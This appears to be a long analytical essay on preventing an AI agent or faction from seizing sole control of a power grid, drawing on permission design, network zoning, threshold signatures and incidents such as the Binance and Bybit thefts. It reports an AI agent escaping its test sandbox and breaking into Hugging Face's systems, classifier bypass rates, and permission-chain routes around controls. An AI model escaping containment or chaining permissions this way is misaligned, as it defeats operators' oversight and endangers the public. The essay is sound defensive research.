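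The paper's access table also makes exceptions to the read-only default. It lets agents write to monitoring services and software development tools, subject to each tool's rules. If an agent could use this access to alter something that a more powerful account later runs, it could start a chain like the one through the maintenance script. Microsoft keeps its access rules in files maintained by the team responsible for each tool. A reviewer must approve every change to the rules, which then takes effect within 30 seconds. Much of the protection against a chain therefore depends on how carefully reviewers check changes to these rules.

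Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved the problem of agents passing work to one another. If a read-only agent writes a report and an agent with wider permissions acts on it, the report works the same way as the edited script. Each agent has stayed within its own limits, so checking them separately will not reveal the problem.

The combined identity offers less protection against a faction. It limits an agent to the powers of the person it works for, so agents working for the most powerful people can be allowed to do the most. Leaving each tool's rules to a different team helps somewhat, because a conspirator would need to win over several teams. But Microsoft sets some rules for the whole platform that the teams cannot override, and whoever controls those rules can influence every tool.

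### Approvals that become routine

Many permission systems rely on a person to approve an agent's riskier actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone proves little about approval fatigue, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

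In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands instead of 937. Having a person approve every step may therefore add very little safety, even though the company can show that someone approved each one.

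Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check its default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than an operator who might black out a city. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

The automated check is not reliable enough to guard a grid alone. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with misleading examples, the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. At a 7% miss rate, ten independent attempts have about an even chance of getting at least one harmful action through. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. On a grid, repeated blocked actions should instead suspend the agent until someone investigates.

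People may be better at catching an agent's mistakes when it asks for approval less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Some of that difference may come from users rejecting safe plans because another approach seems better. Even so, an operator who reviews one switching plan for a storm has a better chance of noticing a mistake than one who approves the switching of 40 breakers one by one. Once the operator approves the plan, the software holds the agent to it.

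The agent should have no say in which of its actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners leave that decision to the system's designers or operators. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor, and that limits should be stricter the more the agent can change and the harder the change would be to undo. On the grid, that would mean reviewing a change to the maintenance scripts more strictly than the opening of one breaker, because the scripts can affect all 12 substations.

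### Identities and permissions that expire

The agencies' guidance, which CISA announced on 1 May 2026, recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. Organisations should keep a register of agents and refuse access to any not on it. No agent should be able to change its own privileges, and any authority it passes on should have an expiry date and a record of who granted it. The software should check permissions at every request. The agencies also advise using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so a grid company that followed the guidance strictly would not let an agent open breakers.

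If each agent has its own identity, operators can trace an action to one agent and cut that agent off without disturbing the others. The guidance also suggests that several agents could jointly approve actions of moderate risk, but their approval would add little assurance if the agents were copies of one model.

Revocable credentials limit an agent's ability to resist removal, the third part of sole control. If the example grid's operators can cancel the agent's credentials and the equipment then rejects them, the agent cannot keep control through its permissions. Credentials that expire automatically are safer still, because nobody has to notice a problem first. Kolhe (2026), who works for the identity-software company Okta, gives the example in *AI Security* of a digital token for factory equipment. The token lists the person responsible, the agent, the system it may use and the one action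 it may take. He suggests that tokens for physical equipment should last between 5 and 60 minutes.

Short-lived tokens make the agent and its operators depend on the server that issues them. A party that captured the server could give itself new tokens and refuse them to the operators. If the server failed during a storm, the agent would stop working within the hour, so the operators would need a way to command the grid without the server. Microsoft's system makes a similar compromise. An agent can work only while the person who delegated its task has an active session, so it may be unable to deal with faults after hours.

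Cancelling a permission also does not undo what someone has already done with it. If the operators take away the agent's right to edit scripts, the line it added will still run that night. Li and colleagues describe an employee who places an order, loses the right to place orders, and then gains the right to authorise payments. He can now authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. Similarly, a grid engineer who moved from writing scripts to approving them could approve a script he had written. When the company revokes a permission, it should therefore suspend unfinished work that depended on that permission.

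### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed hackers linked to North Korea, which rejected the accusation. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attackers had first compromised an engineer's computer in June. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the systems that hold customers' assets.

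In September the attackers used a fake job interview to compromise another employee's computer. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers, one of which gave them permission to deploy software on Binance's systems. *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that on 29 October they worked from one engineer's computer with credentials stolen from the other. The two engineers' combined access let them reach the service that authorises transfers.

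The theft depended on ordinary security mistakes as well as the AI tool. Ori Segal, the head of the security company Cybore, considered the use of Binance's own AI tool the new element. But UA.News' *Expert says Binance internal AI was used in hack* reports that he also listed reused credentials and overly broad deployment permissions among the weaknesses that attackers could exploit without AI. Narrower deployment permissions might have stopped the theft even after the attackers had taken over the tool. The case is therefore good evidence that permission chains are dangerous, but weaker evidence of a danger specific to AI.

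Binance also struggled to revoke the thieves' access once the theft had begun. Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) reports that the attackers emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes. They used a feature of the Ethereum network to keep moving funds after Binance had halted withdrawals. The Geek's *Как хакеры украли $6,3 млрд в криптовалюте*, a Russian account of the theft, explains that Binance had no single key that could immediately cancel the permissions the thieves had created. The exchange had divided its signing power among several parties to protect against theft, but in this case the division slowed the defenders. Any system that requires several keyholders to approve an action therefore also needs a quick way to stop an action already under way.

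Afterwards, Binance cancelled the affected engineers' credentials and rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). By early November, it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. If a grid company cancelled an intruder's credentials this late, the intruder might already have changed the operators' passwords.

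### Going around the permissions

An access matrix records what each party is allowed to do, but an agent that finds a flaw in the software can exceed those permissions. DeBardeleben describes an OpenAI test in July 2026 in which an AI agent escaped its test environment through a previously unknown flaw. It then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for solutions to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days.

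The incident shows that a capable agent can reach systems that nobody gave it permission to use. On the example grid, an agent that broke out of its account in this way could reach whatever the network connected it to, including the control centre and the update server. The incident is not evidence that an ordinary grid agent would try to escape, because OpenAI had told its agent to carry out advanced attacks and had weakened its tendency to refuse.

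## Dividing an industrial network so that no entry point reaches all of it

An AI agent or intruder that gets around its permissions can still reach only the equipment the network connects it to. Engineers therefore divide industrial networks into levels, which separate office computers from machinery, and zones, which can also separate one group of machines from another.

### Levels and zones

Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment by its distance from the physical process. Researchers at Purdue University developed the model in the early 1990s. The last column of the table lists uses of AI from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies.

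| Level | On the example grid | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Breakers and sensors | None, but the readings can train models |
| 1: local controllers | Substation controllers | Small prediction models that spot anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens inside a substation | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervision | The control centre and its archive of readings | Maintenance forecasts and advice to operators |
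| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers | Language models and AI agents, often working on exported data |

An intruder who starts in the office has to cross several boundaries to reach a breaker. But levels alone do not protect the example grid, because an intruder who steals one operator session in the control centre can still reach all 12 substations.

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, also lets engineers divide a network sideways. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between zones. The owner lists every conduit, decides what may pass through it and blocks everything else. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) sets out the official American advice, which LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026) summarise as four zones: the office network, a buffer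 for shared services, the control systems, and an isolated zone for safety equipment.

Zones protect little if one device controls every boundary between them. The wind and solar farms attacked in Poland in December 2025 often had separate segments, but CERT Polska found that the attackers had administrator control of the firewall between the segments. They could therefore open every segment at a site. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password may work at many of them.

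### One-way links

A firewall is software, so whoever controls it can change its rules. A data diode physically restricts data to one direction, from the industrial network to the office network. A single optical fibre connects a light transmitter on the industrial side to a light receiver on the office side. The office side has no transmitter and the industrial side has no receiver, so no password or software change can send a command back through the link.

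Ordinary network connections need replies, which a data diode cannot carry. A computer on the industrial side therefore collects the readings and sends them without waiting for a reply, and a second computer on the office side reassembles them. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it usually numbers its messages and repeats them.

CISA and its partners recommend this general pattern for AI, preferring designs that push data out of the industrial network to designs that give an outside AI system a permanent way in. On the example grid, the AI agent could read data from all 12 substations through diodes but could not send commands to any of them, even if it escaped from its account, provided it had no other route in.

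A diode does not check whether the readings it passes are true. An intruder inside a substation could report a healthy transformer as overheating, and the agent might then advise the operators to disconnect it. If they followed that advice, the false reading would have led to a command even though no command crossed the diode. Operators can guard against this by checking important readings against a second sensor on a different controller.

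Portable media can also bypass a diode. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, used removable drives to reach networks with no outside connection. It reportedly then damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Industrial equipment needs software updates, and if no network can deliver them, somebody has to carry them in. The example grid's update server would therefore remain dangerous even if every substation had a diode, because staff would carry its files past the diodes.

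### Four zones of three substations

Suppose the company divides its 12 substations into four zones of three, each with its own control server, firewall, operator accounts and update server. One stolen session now reaches three substations instead of 12, and a party seeking sole control has to capture three zones to command nine substations.

If an intruder has a 10% chance of capturing the undivided control centre in a given year, it has a 10% chance of commanding all 12 substations. If it instead has a 10% chance of capturing each of the four zones, and the chances are independent, the probability of capturing at least three is 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴, or 0.37%. But the probability of losing at least one zone rises to 34%, since the intruder now has four targets. The company would suffer small losses more often but would be much less likely to lose the whole grid.

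More zones do not always help. With three zones of four substations each, an intruder who captured two zones would control only eight substations, so it would need all three zones, and the probability of sole control falls to 0.1%. The four-zone design better limits the damage from one stolen session, but the three-zone design is better at preventing sole control as defined here.

Either calculation fails if the zones share a weakness. Suppose one administrator account can manage all four zones, and an intruder has a 5% chance of capturing it. The risk of sole control then rises from 0.37% to about 5.4%. An AI agent with permission to command equipment in every zone would also be a shared weakness, as would four agents running on one model. A chief executive who can give orders to all four zone managers is another, though the managers can refuse. Separate ownership of the zones would protect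 better against a faction inside the company.

A forgotten conduit can join zones that the network plan shows as separate. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack on a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attackers first broke into a wind farm's network. Both sites had equipment on a private mobile-data network run by the electricity distribution company, and that network's settings let devices at different sites connect to one another. The attackers used it to reach the heating plant, where they stopped a steam turbine.

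The distribution company had restricted how its own control system could communicate with the wind farm, and the site had complied. But the company had set no rule for the mobile router's management connection, which the attackers used. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to reach an industrial network through a private mobile network, and it found that similar configurations are common in Poland. It advises operators to stop devices on such networks from connecting to each other, and to treat any network they do not control as no more trustworthy than the internet.

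Zones limit who can give commands, but electricity still flows between them. An intruder who disconnected three substations could therefore overload lines elsewhere and perhaps cause a wider blackout.

### Safety controllers and the Triton attack

A safety controller stops equipment when its own sensors detect a dangerous condition, without waiting for a command from the network. In a refinery, it may shut down a process when the pressure gets too high. On a grid, protection relays similarly open a breaker when they measure a dangerous current. An intruder who has captured the control room can still operate the equipment, but only within the limits that the safety controllers enforce.

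In August 2017, attackers used a program called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. US officials later blamed a Russian government research institute. Jeffries and colleagues report that the attackers had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. They tried to use Triton to reprogram a controller, which would have allowed the plant to keep running in dangerous conditions. The controller's code failed an internal check, and the controller shut the process down safely.

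Two barriers should have stopped the attackers earlier. The safety system should have been on its own network, but Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that it was connected to the plant's operations network. The controllers also had a physical key switch, which somebody had left set to "program". According to Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System*, an engineer's workstation could reprogram the controllers only when the switch was in that position. In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, a representative of the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, said that leaving the switch there was probably the customer's most significant mistake.

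According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, staff had left six controllers in program mode, and turning a key meant a ten-minute walk from the control room. They may have left the keys that way for convenience. A physical switch can stop any remote attacker, however capable, but only if people turn it back after every use, even when that is inconvenient. After the attack, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to display an alarm whenever a controller was in program mode, and to remove the key and lock it away.

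A plant manager who belonged to a faction could still order an engineer to turn the key. Giving the keys to a separate safety department and sending the alarm to someone outside the plant would make such an order harder to hide. Some safety functions need no program, and for these Jeffries and colleagues recommend pressure-relief valves, physical barriers and safety logic built from electrical relays, which is harder to attack through a network.

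The refinery's controller had a safe option, which was to stop. A grid is harder to protect this way because opening every breaker causes a blackout. Relays can save the equipment from destruction, but they cannot stop an intruder from cutting off customers with commands that look safe.

### What the agencies advise for AI

CISA and its partner agencies place AI in the Purdue levels according to how companies typically use it. Small models that predict faults or loads are used near the equipment, and language models are used in the business networks. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can invent plausible but false information. People remain responsible for physical safety, and the agencies advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved.

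They also want operators to plan for the AI to fail. An operator should decide in advance how badly an AI system may perform before the plant goes back to ordinary automation or manual control. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Staff should practise checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or machine vibration. This also keeps their manual skills in use.

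The guidance is voluntary, and equipment makers may weaken it without intending to. The agencies warn that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. If the example grid's operator bought such controllers from one maker for all 12 substations, the maker's servers would have a path into all four zones. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether the devices can work without a continuous connection and to keep the right to switch off the AI features.

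In their August 2026 survey, Thapa and colleagues similarly argue that "bounded deployment" should be the default for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions. In a bounded deployment, the owner limits what an AI system may do, what it can connect to and how much damage it could cause. People approve its important actions, and the owner can reverse its changes.

Their main reason is that a person's formal right to overrule an AI system may be worth little in an emergency, because the system may act faster than the operator can follow or give advice the operator has no time to check. They therefore propose judging a defence by how long staff take to contain a problem after it starts, as well as by how accurately the defence detects problems. An alarm that sounds in one second is of little use if the company needs an hour to decide who may disconnect the system.

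They have less evidence for their warning about compromises that spread through a shared AI supply chain. Only 23 of the 226 sources in their survey dealt with failures spreading between systems, and they call the evidence on that subject sparse. Their case for bounded deployment is based more on how these systems work than on past disasters, but limits are much easier to set before a company depends on the AI than afterwards.

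### Why companies connect their networks anyway

Remote operation saves a great deal of labour. CERT Polska notes that the substations at wind and solar farms typically have no staff on site. Suppose that staffing one post around the clock takes five people. The example grid would then need five people for a single operator's desk, 20 for a separate desk in each of the four zones, and 60 for an operator at every substation. The four-zone design is a compromise between cost and security. The company could save money by having one person run all four zones from one computer, but an intruder who captured that computer might then capture all four sessions.

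Analyzing equipment data can also save money. CISA and its partners give a fictional example of a company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. Targets like these show why a manager would want readings from every site in one place.

Dividing the network conflicts only with remote operation. Analysts need readings to come out, which a data diode allows, but remote operators need to send commands in. A company can therefore collect data from the whole grid for analysis while keeping control of each zone separate. This is less convenient, because an analyst who spots a fault has to phone that zone's operator instead of fixing it remotely.

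### When the zones have fallen

If an intruder captures three or more zones, the company can still disconnect the substations from the network and send crews to operate them by hand. If it has enough trained staff for only four substations, it cannot run the whole grid by hand, but it can still deny the intruder sole control.

Staff at the Polish heating plant began to recover at about 7:30 in the morning, while the attacker was still in the network. CERT Polska traced the attacker's activity there until about 10:10. The staff reset the affected controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and no customers lost heat or electricity. The reset also erased records that investigators needed. The plant at first blamed a contractor's mistake, which suggests that staff may have to restore equipment before anyone knows there has been an attack.

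Restarting a grid after a complete blackout is much harder. Most power stations need electricity to start, so grid companies keep some "blackstart" generators that can start without it. One of these supplies the power to start the next station. Crews build several small islands of working grid and join them once their frequencies match.

FERC (2017), the US energy regulator, studied whether grid organisations could restart the grid after a blackout without the computers that monitor and control it. All eight organisations indicated that they could. Their blackstart generators did not depend on those computers, and field staff could take readings and operate equipment on site. The work would take longer, especially in the later stages, when more people have to coordinate. FERC's team recommended backup voice communications, power supplies that outlast the usual substation batteries, regular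 practice, and plans for the field crews' food, shelter and transport.

These findings are encouraging but probably optimistic. The eight organisations were volunteers, and the study team approached them partly because it considered them competent. The team relied on documents, discussions and site visits and did not stage a blackout. It also assumed that the control computers had stopped working, not that an enemy was using them. Against an active intruder, crews would first have to switch each substation to local control, or the intruder could reopen the breakers they had just closed.

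More drastic measures look much less promising. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assessed three options for RAND, an American research organisation. He assumed that a dangerous AI system had spread around the world, and considered only measures with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

The first option was to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer found the effect on computers highly uncertain. The pulse could also wreck the power grids that people would need, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack. The second option, a global internet shutdown, would be very hard to achieve because the network has so many alternative routes, and it would disrupt essential services. The third option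 was to release specialised AI programs to compete with the rogue system or remove it. Vermeer thought this more likely to work than the other two, but it remains speculative, and people might lose control of those programs too.

He concluded that existing tools of this kind are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with partners before a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures such as dividing networks and cutting power to data centres, so his conclusion does not apply to them. Where responders can identify a specific target, he expects more limited measures to do less collateral damage.

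It may be difficult to identify who is behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by AI agents, and one of their key needs was to work out who was responsible. Governments need to know this before they respond abroad, but a substation crew can switch to local control without knowing it.

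## Requiring several keyholders for one action

Splitting a grid into zones cannot divide every form of control over it. The four zones of the example grid may have separate update servers, but if one manufacturer made all their controllers, it probably signs the software for all 12 substations with a single key. Anyone who steals that key can make every substation accept altered software.

A threshold scheme splits a key among n holders so that any k of them can act together, but no fewer. Nuclear launch crews follow a simple two-person version of this rule, and some AI developers use a two-person version to guard model weights.

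### Splitting a secret into shares

Ordinary locks can require several keyholders to act together, but only for small groups. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) considered eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. Every group of five must therefore lack the key to at least one lock. The paper gives the minimum as 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

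Shamir's alternative uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola. To require three keyholders out of five, a dealer (the person or program that creates the shares) hides the secret in a parabola and gives each keyholder one point on it.

Suppose the secret is 5. The dealer picks two more numbers at random, here 3 and 2, and forms f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x². All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means dividing each result by 17 and keeping the remainder.

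| Keyholder (x) | 5 + 3x + 2x² | Share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 19 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 15 |
| 4 | 49 | 15 |
| 5 | 70 | 2 |

The secret is the value of f at x = 0, which no keyholder receives. Any three keyholders can work it out by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. Keyholder i's weight is the product of j/(j − i) over the other two keyholders j. If keyholders 1, 2 and 3 meet, their weights are 3, −3 and 1. They calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 1 × 15 = 39, then divide by 17 and take the remainder, 5, which is the secret.

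A thief with only the first two shares can calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 2 = 24 but still has to add the third share. If the third share is 15, the secret is 5. If it is 16, the secret is 6, and if it is 0, the secret is 7. Each of the 17 possible third shares gives a different secret, and all 17 are equally likely because the dealer chose the other two numbers at random. The thief therefore knows no more about the secret than someone with no shares, and a faster computer would not help. Real systems use a prime number far larger than 17, so a guess has almost no chance of being right.

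The scheme can survive losses and thefts at the same time. If a fire destroys two of the five shares and a thief copies two of the remaining three, the holders of those three shares can still recover the secret, but the thief cannot.

Secret sharing protects a key only while the key is split into shares. The dealer who splits it has the whole key at the start, and the computer that combines the shares has it at the end. Whoever controls that computer can copy the key and use it again without the keyholders.

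### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signatures remove that weak point. A digital signature is a number that someone computes from a message and a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. In a threshold signature, each keyholder does part of the computation with their own share of the private key, and a computer combines the results.

The same numbers give a simplified example. Suppose that signing a certain message means multiplying the private key by 4. Someone with the whole key would get 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves 3. The keyholders instead multiply 4 by their weight and their share:

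- Keyholder 1 gets 4 × 3 × 10 = 120, which leaves 1.
- Keyholder 2 gets 4 × (−3) × 2 = −24, which leaves 10.
- Keyholder 3 gets 4 × 1 × 15 = 60, which leaves 9.

These add up to 20, which again leaves 3, and nobody had to assemble the key. In this toy version, anyone who saw a keyholder's result could work out that keyholder's share, so real schemes mix a fresh random number into each result. Keyholders can also generate the key jointly from the start, so that no dealer knows it.

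A simpler design than threshold signatures gives each keyholder their own complete key, and the equipment counts the valid signatures. This leaves a record of who signed, which many threshold signatures do not. But a threshold signature looks like an ordinary one, so it works with older equipment that can check only one signature.

### The internet's root key

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A chain of digital signatures protects many of these translations against forgery. The chain starts with one key for the "root", the top level of the system. IANA, which manages the root, keeps copies of this key in tamper-resistant signing devices at two sites in the United States.

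The table combines the roles in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), *Key Ceremony Roles* and *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024).

| Who | What they hold or do |
|---|---|
| Seven crypto officers per site, from outside organisations | Each has the key to a safe deposit box holding a smart card. Three cards activate the signing device. |
| Ceremony administrator | Runs the ceremony from a script and holds a guard key that every box also needs |
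| Internal witness | Records any departure from the script and accompanies the administrator in the secure rooms |
| Two safe controllers | Open the safe with the cards and the safe with the signing devices |
| Seven recovery shareholders, also outsiders | Hold secret shares, five of which recover the key that protects the backups |

According to a conference talk by Ondřej Filip, IANA holds four ceremonies a year, alternating between Culpeper in Virginia and El Segundo in California, and records them all on video. At least three officers must attend, and IANA tries to have four in case one cannot complete the task. Counting the auditor and other staff, a ceremony needs at least 13 people if nobody fills two roles.

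The company Verisign, not the officers, signs the root's everyday contents. It uses shorter-lived keys, and the ceremony's purpose is to sign those keys. Each of these signatures is valid for at most 21 days, so Verisign cannot keep using a key indefinitely without IANA's approval.

The smart cards all have the same PIN, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the protection comes from the safes, the boxes and the witnesses. Three dishonest officers could not use the root key by themselves, because they would need staff to let them into the room and open the safes.

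Such a system can fail without an attacker. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reports that staff found a faulty safe mechanism on 11 February, the day before a ceremony. Four days later, Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that staff had opened the safe.

Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. The trade blog Domain Incite reported that the El Segundo officers lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States. Without another ceremony, computers that check the signatures would have begun rejecting DNS answers in July. In a June presentation, IANA (2020) said that spreading roles around the world to prevent collusion was "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from such a threat.

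Four officers mailed their keys to IANA employees in tamper-evident bags and watched the April ceremony by video. Mirjam Kühne writes that IANA signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three, in case it could not hold another ceremony soon.

For that one ceremony, IANA's own employees held keys that outsiders normally hold. The officers could have objected to a misuse they saw on video, but they could not have withheld their keys. IANA had also drilled open the boxes of two officers who had resigned. The officers therefore cannot stop IANA if it is determined to act openly, but they make it very hard for anyone to use the root key in secret.

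### Several signatures on a software update

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for software update systems that have to stay secure even after someone steals a key. It divides the approval of updates among roles, and a role can have several keys and require a minimum number of signatures. Software on the receiving equipment checks the signatures instead of automatically accepting whatever the update server sends.

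On the example grid, a substation controller would go through these steps before installing an update:

1. It reads a short, frequently renewed file that identifies the latest release. A server can sign this automatically.
2. It checks that the release's files belong together and are no older than the ones it already has.
3. It reads the list of approved updates and counts the valid signatures. If the company requires three and finds only two, the controller stops.
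4. It calculates a digital fingerprint of the update and compares it with the fingerprint on the signed list.

The Update Framework (TUF) does not allow "online" keys, which a server uses automatically, for any role that the equipment ultimately relies on to verify the content of updates. An intruder who captured the update server could therefore withhold a security fix but could not make the substations accept altered software.

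A separate "root" role, unrelated to the DNS root, lists who holds the other keys. Replacing the root keyholders requires enough signatures from both the old and new keyholders, so an intruder with a minority of the keys cannot remove the honest majority.

Companies can choose how many signatures an update requires. *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, documentation from the software company Foundries.io, describes a setup that requires two signatures to update devices in use but only one to update test devices. For a power grid, this setup is sensible only if the test devices cannot control a real circuit breaker.

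An update can carry several signatures and still be unsafe. CrowdStrike itself released its faulty update in 2024, and extra signers who had not tested it might well have approved it. Signers add more protection if each one builds the update separately from its source code, compares the fingerprint and tries it on spare equipment.

### The odds with five keyholders

Suppose an intruder has a 0.1 chance of compromising each of five keyholders in a given year, and the chances are independent. If the grid company requires three signatures, the intruder needs at least three keyholders:

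- exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- all five: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

The total is about 0.0086, compared with 0.1 for a single keyholder.

Now suppose all five read the proposed action on the same screen, and an intruder has a 0.05 chance of deceiving them all by falsifying what it shows. The intruder's total chance of success becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 0.058. Requiring all five signatures would reduce it only to about 0.05, because the false screen would still deceive all five.

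The lower figure assumes that the keyholders are really separate and that they know what they are signing. Two large cryptocurrency thefts illustrate these assumptions.

In March 2022, thieves took about $620 million from Ronin, a network that moved money in and out of the online game Axie Infinity. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them. A fifth belonged to Axie DAO, an organisation connected with the game, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf in late 2021. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody removed the permission. The thieves broke into Sky Mavis and could therefore produce all five signatures. The company noticed the theft six days later, after a user could not withdraw money.

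If nine independent validators each had a 0.1 chance of compromise, an intruder would have about a 0.0009 chance of getting five keys. With one company holding four keys, the chance rises to about 0.041, because an intruder in that company needs only one more. The leftover permission raises it to about 0.1, the same as for a single key. Sky Mavis later required eight signatures, which made outsiders' keys necessary but meant that losing any two keys would stop withdrawals.

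If a grid company requires three of five keys to approve an update, and three of its own employees hold keys, the chief executive could order all three to sign. If the company holds only two keys, and a neighbouring grid company, the regulator and an independent engineer hold the others, a faction inside the company needs help from outside. The company would then also need an outsider's approval for every legitimate update, which is slower and gives outsiders some influence over its work.

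In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, without needing to steal the signers' keys. Bybit required several people to approve transfers from one of its main wallets, which they did through a web page from another company, Safe. Intruders had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the page. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

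More signers using the same page would probably have approved the transaction too. Each signer needs a separate device that shows, in words they understand, exactly what they are about to sign. Bybit's signers had separate signing devices, but these did not display the transaction in a form that people could easily check. On a power grid, an intruder may control the screens in the control room, as the AI models did in Booz Allen's laboratory, so a keyholder could compare the request with a reading from a crew at the substation.

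### Lost keys and slow emergencies

A higher threshold makes theft harder, but it also makes accidents more likely to stop the legitimate owners from acting. In the table, each of the five keyholders again has a 0.1 chance of being compromised, and a separate 0.1 chance of being unavailable when the company needs a signature.

| Signatures needed | Chance that an intruder gets enough keys | Chance that too few keyholders are available |
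|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to approve an action is a reasonable compromise when theft and unavailability are equally likely and equally harmful. Blocking an action also takes three keyholders. If four had to approve, a faction with only two keys could not command anything, but it could block every action and so gain one part of sole control, the ability to exclude others.

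The last column, like the middle one, depends on the keyholders being independent of one another. In April 2020 the pandemic kept the root key's officers at home all at once. A grid company whose keyholders all live in the region it supplies could be unable to reach them during a blackout, when it needs them.

Organisations also need to notice lost keys before an emergency. IANA requires its seven recovery shareholders to prove every year that they still have their shares. If three of the seven lost theirs, the other four could not recover the backup key.

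Speed is a harder problem. If the company needs signatures from three of its five keyholders at 3 a.m., and each has an even chance of answering the phone, it has a 50% chance of getting them. Protection relays must act too quickly for anyone to approve each action. In the October 2026 theft from Binance, the exchange's divided signing power slowed its attempt to cancel the thieves' permissions.

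One solution is to require fewer approvals for stopping an action than for starting one. On the example grid, any one keyholder could freeze a software update, but three would have to agree to release it. This works well for updates because a substation can usually run on its old software for another day. The same rule would be dangerous for breakers, since one compromised keyholder with a general "stop" command could black out the region.

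A company can also sign some orders in advance. IANA does this every quarter, and its policy lets it prepare extra signatures if it expects trouble holding future ceremonies. It must keep these in secure storage until they are due for use. A grid company could prepare an order to restore the last trusted version of its software. But a thief could use the signed order without the keyholders, so the order should only be able to restore software that the company still considers safe.

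### AI agents as keyholders

An AI agent could hold one of the keys. It would be available at any hour and might check requests more carefully than a tired person would. In Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent, an automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did.

The benefit depends on how many keys one model holds. Suppose an intruder has the same 0.1 chance of compromising the model as of compromising a person, and that three of five signatures are enough:

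| Keyholders | Chance that an intruder gets three keys |
|---|---|
| Five people, or four people and one AI agent | 0.0086 |
| Three people and two copies of one model | 0.028 |
| Two people and three copies of one model | 0.1 |

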